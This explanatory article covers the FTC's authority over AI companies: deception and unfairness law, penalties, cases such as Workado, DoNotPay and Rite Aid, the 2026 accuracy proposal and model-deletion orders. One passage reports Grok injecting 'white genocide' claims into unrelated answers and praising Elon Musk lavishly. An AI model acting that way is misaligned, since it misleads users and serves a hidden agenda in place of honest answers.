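# The US Federal Trade Commission and the Regulation of AI Companies

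## The FTC's legal powers over AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, protects US consumers from dishonest and harmful business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. It has seats for five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. Most of the agency's work is law enforcement. Staff investigate companies, and the commissioners decide whether to sue or settle. The FTC does not issue licences, and nobody needs its approval before releasing an AI model.

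Congress has passed no general statute on AI, though it has dealt with single problems such as intimate deepfakes. Most other federal regulators each cover one industry, such as banking, medicines or aviation. The FTC became the main federal enforcer against AI companies largely because the central provision of its statute names no industry or technology. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC explained that Congress had deliberately kept the wording general because any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date or leave loopholes. The same wording therefore covers both chatbots and door-to-door sales. The FTC's (2025) overview of its powers notes that it has no authority over banks, federal credit unions or common carriers, such as telephone companies. It also notes that the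 Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. This definition would include a company that sells access to a model but exclude a genuine non-profit research group.

### Deception, unfairness and competition

The FTC set out three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement, which explains how the agency interprets the law but does not bind the public as a rule does. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The company need not intend to deceive. A start-up that claims its software can diagnose skin cancer deceives its customers if the claim is false or if it never had evidence for it, even if it sincerely believes the claim.

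A practice can be unfair even if it involves no misleading claim. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they must have no reasonable way to avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. In the 1980 letter from which Congress later took this test, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety, and that a small harm to a great many people can be enough. It also said that weighing the benefits includes considering the burdens a remedy would impose, such as weaker incentives to innovate. The FTC assumed that consumers can normally protect themselves by shopping around, and reserved the law for sellers who obstruct that choice, such as a firm that took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until they agreed to buy parts or services. The FTC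 added that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which could make it harder to bring a case about distress caused by a chatbot unless the agency can also show a danger to health.

The FTC's competition powers cover mergers and the treatment of rivals. The agency can act against unfair methods of competition, which include any violation of the main antitrust statutes, the Sherman and Clayton Acts. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Future of Life Institute's *Federal Trade Commission* recounts that the agency filed a complaint in 2021 against the AI chip maker Nvidia, which then abandoned its proposed $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm.

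### From complaint to order

An investigation may start with consumer complaints, a letter from an advocacy group, or a newspaper story about a product. FTC staff can first ask questions informally. To compel answers, they need a resolution approved by the commissioners. The company then receives a civil investigative demand (CID), a subpoena for documents, testimony or written answers. According to the FTC's overview, the agency can also serve a CID on companies outside the reach of any American court, which matters for AI developers based abroad. A company that thinks the demand is too broad can petition the commissioners to narrow or quash it, but ignoring it risks a court order and then punishment for contempt. Investigations are normally secret, so the public often first hears of one from the company or a leak.

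When staff believe they have a case, the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The threshold is low, and the vote is not a finding of guilt. Many companies settle at this point by signing a consent order, which is binding but usually involves no admission of wrongdoing. The FTC takes public comments on the order, generally for thirty days, before making it final. If a company contests the complaint, the case may go to an administrative law judge inside the agency. Appeals from that judge go to the commissioners, who voted for the complaint, and then to a federal court of appeals. Alternatively, the FTC can ask a federal district court directly for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act.

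A final order commonly lasts twenty years and may require much more than the statute does, such as outside audits, regular reports or the deletion of data. Because so many cases end in consent orders, judges have had few chances to decide how Section 5 applies to AI. Much of what is treated as law in this area is therefore the FTC's own interpretation of the statute.

### Penalties and refunds

Section 5 by itself provides no civil penalty (a fine paid to the government) for a first violation. This is probably because "unfair" and "deceptive" are such general words that a company may learn only from the complaint that its conduct was unlawful. Congress instead attached fines to violations that occur after an order or a detailed rule has specified what the company must avoid. A company can therefore make a false claim about an AI product, sign a consent order and pay no fine. The FTC can also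 seek penalties from a company that knowingly repeats a practice already condemned in a case against someone else, but only if that case was litigated to a decision, so a consent order with one AI company does not expose others to these penalties.

Refunds for customers have been harder for the FTC to get since 2021. For decades, it used Section 13(b) to ask judges for refunds along with an injunction. In one such case, a court ordered a payday lender named Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion (Justia, *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2021). The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions and concerns conduct that is under way or about to begin. Section 19 does allow refunds, but with conditions, and he thought Congress was unlikely to have written those conditions if the FTC could collect the same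 money without meeting them.

The FTC's remaining route to court-ordered refunds is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must first win an order in its own administrative proceeding. It must then sue in federal court within three years of the violation and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That last requirement might well protect an AI firm that oversold its product out of enthusiasm. Companies can still agree to refunds in a settlement, and some AI companies have. A 2021 bill to restore the FTC's old power to seek refunds directly in federal court, H.R. 2668, never became law.

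Five routes do lead to money without that detour.

| Route | What it forbids | What the FTC can obtain | An AI use it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an FTC order | Whatever the order prohibits | Civil penalties, injunctions, other court relief | Repeating a claim about an AI product that the order bars |
| Fake-reviews rule (2024) | Creating, selling or knowingly buying fake reviews and testimonials | Civil penalties for knowing violations; refunds | AI-written reviews by customers who do not exist |
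| Impersonation rule (2024) | Posing as a government body or a business | Civil penalties; refunds | A cloned voice that claims to be a bank's fraud department |
| COPPA, the children's privacy law (amended 2025) | Collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents and their consent | Civil penalties; refunds | Passing children's data to an AI developer for training without separate consent |
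| Take It Down Act (2025) | A platform's failure to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalties | Sexual deepfakes of real people |

The maximum for each of these penalties is $53,088 per violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation every January, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had left statisticians without the price data for October 2025. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), instructed agencies to keep the old amounts.

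If a shop knowingly buys 200 AI-written reviews attributed to customers who do not exist, and a court treats each review as one violation, the maximum penalty is 200 × $53,088, or $10,617,600. The actual penalty would probably be much lower, since the judge must consider the shop's culpability, its record and its ability to pay. Wolff (2024), in *FTC Finalizes Rule Prohibiting Fake Reviews*, observed that the rule leaves open how to count violations. If the whole purchase counted as one violation, the maximum would be $53,088.

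All five commissioners, from both parties, voted for the reviews rule, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). FTC staff guidance describes two limits that matter for AI: a shop that merely hosts customers' reviews has no duty under the rule to screen them for fakes, and advertisers may use AI-generated avatars as long as the testimonial is not fake or false. The rule remained in effect after the change of administration, and staff sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, according to the National Law Review.

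The impersonation rule has a larger gap, which is that it doesn't cover the impersonation of private individuals. The FTC can use the rule to seek refunds and penalties from scammers who pose as officials or businesses, but not from one who clones a grandchild's voice to beg for bail money. That is still deception under Section 5, but Section 5 carries no penalty for a first offence. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, and asked whether it should also cover AI platforms that know, or have reason to know, that customers are using their tools for such fraud. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, cited voice-cloning scams of this kind in a statement on the proposal. The extension was still a proposal when she left office in January 2025.

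Amendments to the COPPA rule took effect in June 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company must now get separate consent from parents before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* reports that the FTC does not regard disclosure for training AI as integral. The ordinary parental consent requirement still governs what the company itself collects and uses.

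The Take It Down Act is the closest to an AI statute on the list, although it covers real photographs as well as fabricated ones. Since 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) has enforced the Act's requirement that platforms give people a way to request removal of an image, and take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has since sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexual one. The violation described in the letters was the lack of any process for victims to request removal, not the offering of the tools.

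All these routes are narrow. The FTC has attempted one broad rule. In August 2022 it opened a rulemaking on "commercial surveillance" with 95 questions about the collection of personal data, data security and automated decisions, but it never proposed a text. The required procedure is a large part of the reason. Before making a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, the agency must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must offer hearings with some cross-examination. Even the reviews rule, which hardly anybody opposed in principle, took from November 2022 to August 2024.

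### Khan, Ferguson and the reach of existing law

Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for her critique of Amazon's market power, became chair of the FTC in June 2021. In February 2023 the agency set up an Office of Technology, whose technologists work alongside its lawyers. They help write technical questions for companies, examine the systems and documents the companies provide, test whether AI products can do what their sellers claim, and advise on remedies that engineers could carry out. An agency that relies on general law needs technologists more than one with detailed technical rules, because it has to work out in each case what the software did and whom it harmed.

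Two months later the FTC issued a joint statement with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The four agencies declared that their existing powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices, and Khan added that the laws on the books contain no exemption for AI. In May 2023 Khan published an article in the *New York Times* under the headline "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How." Khan compared the moment with the mid-2000s, when a few internet companies built their businesses on mass data collection while officials looked on, and warned of fraud, discrimination, and a handful of firms' control over computing power and data. Despite the headline, the article was mostly an argument for using the laws the FTC already had. Khan was surely right that those laws cover AI, since nothing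 in Section 5 exempts software, but the FTC's power to forbid a practice is less effective when a first offence carries no financial penalty.

Andrew Ferguson, previously Virginia's solicitor general and a Republican commissioner since 2024, became chair in January 2025. In a pitch for the job that Punchbowl News published the month before, he had promised to end the FTC's attempt to become an AI regulator. He and Khan both accepted that Section 5 applies to AI companies, but they differed over how broadly to apply it. As a commissioner, Ferguson had voted for cases over false claims about AI products but dissented from the case against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

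### Presidential control

An FTC chair needs the votes of other commissioners, whom the President could not dismiss at will until 2025. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision against President Roosevelt's dismissal of an earlier FTC commissioner.

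On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution vests the executive power in a single President, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can remove the people who wield it. He cited a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that the President could dismiss heads of department. *Humphrey's Executor* had rested on the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power. The majority held that, whatever the position in 1935, the agency exercises it now, because it enforces some 80 statutes, makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court.

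Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called the decision "grievously wrong". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters argued that the Constitution has no general provision on removal, that the founding generation disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a ruling the same day, should be the exception. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, conceded that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers had it known that the President would control them.

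FTC commissioners vote on complaints and settlements and authorise compulsory demands, and the President can now dismiss a commissioner over any of these votes. This applies both to ordinary cases, such as those about fake reviews, and to the FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The power to dismiss commissioners also gives more force to presidential instructions such as the December 2025 executive order, which called on the FTC to explain how its statute applies to AI models.

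The Democratic seats have stayed empty. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican, left in November 2025 to become a federal prosecutor in Utah, leaving only Ferguson and Mark Meador on the commission. At the time of the ruling, NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that only Republicans remained. Two members can still act because the FTC's rules set the quorum at a majority of the commissioners in office. Congress could set a higher quorum by statute, an option the Congressional Research Service raises for commissions of this kind. The Senate could then hold up the agency's work by declining to confirm nominees.

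## False claims about AI and the dispute over accurate answers

In most of its AI cases, the FTC has examined whether a company's product can do what its advertising claims and what evidence the company had for the claim. Commissioners of both parties have mostly agreed about these cases. That agreement does not extend to the FTC's July 2026 proposal to apply the law of deception to the way developers shape their models' answers.

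### Workado and the deception test

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text.

The deception test starts with a claim that is likely to mislead. Workado expressly claimed 98 percent accuracy, so nobody had to infer the claim, and the test result suggested that it was false. As a second ground, the FTC alleged that Workado had never tested whether the detector was as accurate on marketing copy and other plain text, which customers typically submitted, in a passage of the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025). Without such evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, Workado would have broken the law even if the tool had later turned out to work. The company also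 claimed that the model had learned from blogs, Wikipedia and essays. According to the complaint, the training text consisted of abstracts of scholarly articles, which may be why the detector did so badly on anything else.

The claim must also be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Workado's customers could not inspect the training data, and a precise percentage looks like a measurement. The law is more lenient toward puffery, which is vague praise that buyers are expected to discount. Workado also called its detector "one of the most trusted", according to the security news site CyberScoop, and that claim would probably have been lawful by itself. Materiality, the remaining element, was easy to show because accuracy is the only reason to buy a detector.

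Workado may well have believed its own figure. CyberScoop reported that the company had neither built nor trained the model, which came from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. But good faith is no defence, so a start-up that resells someone else's model is responsible for its own claims about that model. The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Workado also had to notify its customers but, as a first offender, paid no fine. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, as saying that unsupported claims also make it harder for legitimate sellers of AI products to reach customers.

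### Operation AI Comply

The FTC had already brought similar cases under Khan, and on 25 September 2024 it announced five of them together as Operation AI Comply. The best known was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers that they could sue for assault without a human lawyer. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The order became final in January 2025.

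Three of the cases were against sellers of business opportunities, who charged people for online shops and claimed that AI would help make them profitable. Ascend Ecom promised that its "cutting edge" AI tools would soon earn customers thousands of dollars a month. The FTC alleged that these customers lost at least $25 million. FBA Machine, which promised guaranteed income, allegedly cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training and tens of thousands of dollars for a ready-made shop.

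AI was mostly a selling point in these schemes. Sellers made similar promises before AI became fashionable, and the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule has long required written evidence for claims about earnings. The rule gives the agency another way to seek refunds and penalties, one it did not have against DoNotPay.

The commissioners voted 5–0 for these four cases. They split 3–2 over the fifth, against the writing tool Rytr, where the complaint was based on what customers could do with the product.

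Other cases from Khan's last year dealt with claims about safety and fairness. NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, claimed that AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying. In July 2024 it settled this and other charges by the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney, agreeing to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s. Evolv Technologies sold AI-based weapon scanners to schools and, according to the FTC, exaggerated how well they could tell weapons from harmless belongings. Its November 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people.

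### From Khan to Ferguson

Ferguson voted for the case against IntelliVision and wrote separately about the word "bias", which can mean several things in software. In his view, a company that uses the word without defining it must be able to prove its claim in every sense that a reasonable buyer might give the word. This is a demanding standard, and Khan would probably not have objected to it.

As chair, Ferguson kept bringing cases over false product claims, much as his predecessor had. In March 2025 the FTC announced a suit against Click Profit, another seller of supposedly AI-powered online shops, whose customers had allegedly lost at least $14 million. A case against Workado followed in April. In August the agency sued Air AI, which sold software for automated telephone conversations. It alleged that the company had misled small businesses about what the software could do, how much they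 could earn from it and whether they could get their money back. Some of the businesses lost as much as $250,000.

FTC staff began publishing guidance on AI in blog posts in April 2020, when Andrew Smith, then the head of consumer protection, urged companies to be open about their use of algorithms and to test them for discrimination. In "Keep your AI claims in check", a February 2023 post, staff lawyer Michael Atleson asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating and whether their product used AI at all. Three months later he warned about chatbots that steer people, and wrote that users should know when a recommendation stems from a commercial relationship. A February 2024 post covered companies that quietly rewrite their terms of service so that they can train AI on customers' data.

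In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 posts from Khan's term, including guidance on AI. In October it reported further removals, including a post about AI models that anyone can download. None of the posts had legal force, so the removals did not change what Section 5 forbids. But small companies lost a free, plain-language explanation of how the agency's staff interpreted it.

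### The proposal of July 2026

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state regulation of AI with a single national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain how the federal ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs". The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

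The deadline passed in March 2026, and in May Colorado repealed and rewrote its law. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), some observers assumed the agency had quietly dropped the idea. But on 1 July the FTC released a proposed policy statement after a 2–0 vote and invited comments until the end of the month. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed.

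The FTC reasons that AI companies sell their assistants as helpful and reliable, so users expect the most accurate answer the system can give. A company that secretly steers the system towards another aim misleads those users, whatever its motive, and cannot use a state law that required the steering as a defence. It can avoid liability by disclosing the aim. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, and that a line in the terms of service is not enough.

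### What companies promise and what users expect

The FTC's first premise is that the AI industry has promised "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. It infers this promise from marketing slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". Bilal Sayyed, who headed the FTC's policy planning office during Trump's first term, supports parts of the proposal but not this inference. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he regards much of the quoted language as puffery. He points out that under the agency's own 1983 policy, an implied claim that is not clear from the advertisement itself needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that people understood it that way. The FTC would have to gather this evidence for each company and each claim.

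The companies also make different promises. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission by those two digital rights groups and EFF, contrasts xAI's offer of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure". A buyer could reasonably expect the two products to behave differently. A test could refute Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy, but it is difficult to imagine one that would refute "thinking partner".

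For its second premise, about what users expect, the FTC relies on a *Forbes* article's figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the proposal, offers similar evidence in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of American adults use chatbots, and research showing that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on its sources only 1 percent of the time. People who rarely check an answer are unlikely to notice that someone has biased it. This is the best argument for the proposal, because consumers cannot shop around for an honest product if they cannot tell which products are dishonest.

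But users can trust an answer without holding any belief about how the developer trained the model. Sayyed observes that the figure is equally consistent with users expecting a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that this will often match what consumers expect. It also admits in a footnote that bias may be hard to distinguish from acceptable design.

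Keith Fentonmiller (2026) objected more bluntly in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, published on the technology site Techdirt. He compared the proposal with the agency's failed attempt in 1978 to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, and added that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The law does not require that a consumer was actually deceived, but the agency had no survey of what users believe about the aims of these systems, and it could have commissioned one before writing the statement. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand reports from companies to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens at all.

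### Accuracy and steering

The third premise requires that there be an accurate answer from which a developer has departed. Questions about a date or a drug dose have one, but Sayyed doubts that requests for marriage advice or a persuasive essay do. The digital rights groups argue that there is no neutral version of a language model for the FTC to treat as a baseline. A model that has had only its initial training on text is of little practical use, and developers make it useful through further training that reflects human judgements about which answers are better.

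Opponents also deny that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), with 20 counterparts from other jurisdictions, cites a genetic tool for predicting disease that worked less well for non-white patients because its data came mostly from white patients. Correcting that bias would make the predictions more accurate. But the FTC's concern has some basis. A lender could adjust a model to approve equal shares of two groups even where their repayment records differ, and the adjusted model might predict defaults less well. Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on the task and the data, so a general presumption either way is likely to be wrong in many cases.

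Under the FTC's theory, hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, are not deceptive in themselves. The FTC also exempts refusals to produce illegal content and limits that prevent cyberattacks. Sayyed welcomes the exemption for hallucinations but finds the others hard to derive from the law of deception, since a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. The FTC's examples of improper steering include "equity", the correction of "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". Its main evidence that companies steer answers this way is one Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

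A better-documented example has the opposite political slant. In 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The digital rights groups cite this and a later version of Grok that praised Elon Musk lavishly, and complain that the FTC took no action over either. These are probably the known incidents closest to what the agency describes, because xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking.

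Even these critics accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. A chatbot sold as politically neutral but given hidden instructions to favour one party would be a fairly conventional case. The FTC could bring it without having to argue what the whole industry has implied.

### Freedom of speech

Some of the strongest opposition came from free-market groups that share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, agree that a patchwork of state rules burdens a national market. But they object that enforcing the policy would make the government a judge of ideology, because it would have to compare a company's stated values with its model's answers. They argue that a video game may promote political values without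 announcing them, and nobody calls that deception. The comparison is only partly convincing, because players can see a game's story for themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal may not know what the answer left out.

The digital rights groups compare AI developers to newspapers. They argue that hardly anyone would call it consumer protection if the FTC told newspapers to print a prominent warning whenever an undisclosed ideology had outweighed accuracy. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as protected expression. The Court added that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. But the Court did not decide whether training an AI model counts as expression, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion.

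The FTC would presumably reply that it forbids no viewpoint and asks only for honesty. The First Amendment does not protect commercial deception, and it lets the government require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A statement that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be neither factual nor uncontroversial to a company that thinks its corrections make the model more accurate. The digital rights groups suggest that a law could instead require developers to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. This text already exists, so the company would not have to describe its own motives. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts. Publishing them would reveal less about steering done during training.

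### Compliance with state law

The FTC makes two claims in the last premise. The first, which Sayyed and the digital rights groups both accept, is that a company cannot excuse deception by saying that a state law required it. The second, which is controversial, is that federal law displaces a state law that forces companies to deceive their customers.

Critics answer that the FTC cannot displace state law with a policy statement. Congress can do so by statute, an agency can sometimes do so through binding rules that Congress has authorised, and courts decide whether a conflict exists. Section 5 contains no provision expressly displacing state law. The only case the FTC cites on the point, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), concerned natural gas pipelines. Congress had given a federal regulator detailed control over those pipelines, but it has given the FTC no comparable control over AI.

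Federal and state law conflict when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The FTC itself says that adequate disclosure prevents deception, so a developer could adjust its model as Colorado requires, tell users that it has done so, and comply with both laws. Sayyed raises this objection to the FTC's argument, and it seems decisive unless a state forbids the disclosure.

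Colorado's rewritten law also fits the FTC's description poorly. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. The law also divides liability between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. The FTC worries that this liability will push developers to alter their models' outputs, which is possible. The attorneys general reply that customers expect a product to obey the law, and that an employer who buys a hiring tool would be more surprised to learn that it illegally rejects older applicants.

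The digital rights groups point to a policy statement on open access to the internet that another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, adopted in 2005 and later tried to enforce. In 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, but a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any duty that Congress had given it. The FTC has a stronger legal basis when it sues over deception, which Section 5 plainly forbids, but a court would still decide for itself whether that section overrides a state law such as Colorado's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

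## Harmful uses of AI, liability of toolmakers and orders to delete models

The FTC cannot easily charge a company with making false claims about an AI system that the company never mentions. The drugstore chain Rite Aid did not disclose to shoppers that it used facial recognition, and it told employees not to reveal this to customers or the media. The FTC (2023) sued the company in a Pennsylvania federal court on 19 December 2023, relying on unfairness, which does not require a misleading claim.

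### Rite Aid's watchlist

Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they put at least tens of thousands of people on a watchlist. The watchlist pictures came mostly from security cameras and employees' phones. Other cameras photographed everyone who entered the store. Software from outside vendors compared each face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score was above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert usually omitted the score, so employees could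 not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

The FTC blamed the system's errors on a lack of basic precautions. Rite Aid's policy called for evenly lit pictures of people facing the camera, but employees regularly uploaded blurred or dark ones. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results and did not count false matches during its own pilot. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

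Some of the results were implausible. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. According to the FTC, those alerts made up nearly 5 percent of all alerts in that period, which implies a total of just over 20,000. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, but they entered no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts, so the error rate is unknown.

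About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. People in these areas were therefore more likely to be surveilled and probably more likely to suffer from the software's mistakes. Rite Aid never checked whether the software worked less well for some groups. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the error.

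### The unfairness test

The test first requires substantial injury. Employees who acted on false matches followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues, and sent people away without their medicines. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was distressed. The FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional harm alone as substantial injury, but here humiliation came with searches, calls to the police and lost access to medicine.

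Shoppers also could not reasonably avoid the injury. They did not know about the cameras, so they had no reason to choose a different pharmacy, and they could not tell in advance that their face resembled a blurred picture of a stranger.

On the last part of the test, the FTC asserted in its complaint that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, but gave no reasons. The FTC objected to Rite Aid using the system without reasonable precautions. Rite Aid could have argued that less theft means lower prices and safer staff, but it would have kept most of those benefits if it had used better pictures, testing and training.

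Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations when it settled, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped before the FTC began investigating. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned press coverage was imminent. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide who was right.

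### The terms of the order

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the court entered the order on 26 February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also sets conditions for any other automated biometric system and for later use of facial recognition. According to the FTC, Rite Aid would need solid proof that a system was accurate before deploying it, and would have to shut it down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm. It would also have to post clear notices, investigate complaints, and write to anyone it added to a watchlist or acted against. The notices would let shoppers go elsewhere, which they could not do when the cameras were secret.

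Rite Aid paid no fine, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) points out, even though the FTC also accused it of violating a 2010 order on data security, and such a violation can bring civil penalties. The company's bankruptcy may explain the lack of a fine. Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025, as Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*. The ban had more than three years left to run, so its conditions are now useful mainly to other retailers, as a guide to what the FTC considered reasonable.

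### How the FTC orders a company to delete a model

Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. Here a company gives up the data it wrongly obtained or used, along with the models or algorithms it built with that data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model keeps what it learned from the data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of the data's value.

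In its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, the FTC alleged that the company had deceived users about its facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. Everalbum had to delete the photos. The order also gave it ninety days to destroy any "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data, the law firm Mintz (2024) reports.

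The FTC relies heavily on companies to confirm that they have complied with its orders. Rite Aid's chief executive, for example, had to certify every year that the company was following the FTC's order. A false certificate would carry legal risk, but an outsider would struggle to prove that no copy of a deleted model survives, because a model is a set of files that a company can copy in minutes.

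No statute mentions orders to delete models. As an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter traced the authority for them to the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", in a passage that Mintz quotes. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel also discuss "fencing-in" terms, which are meant to prevent future violations.

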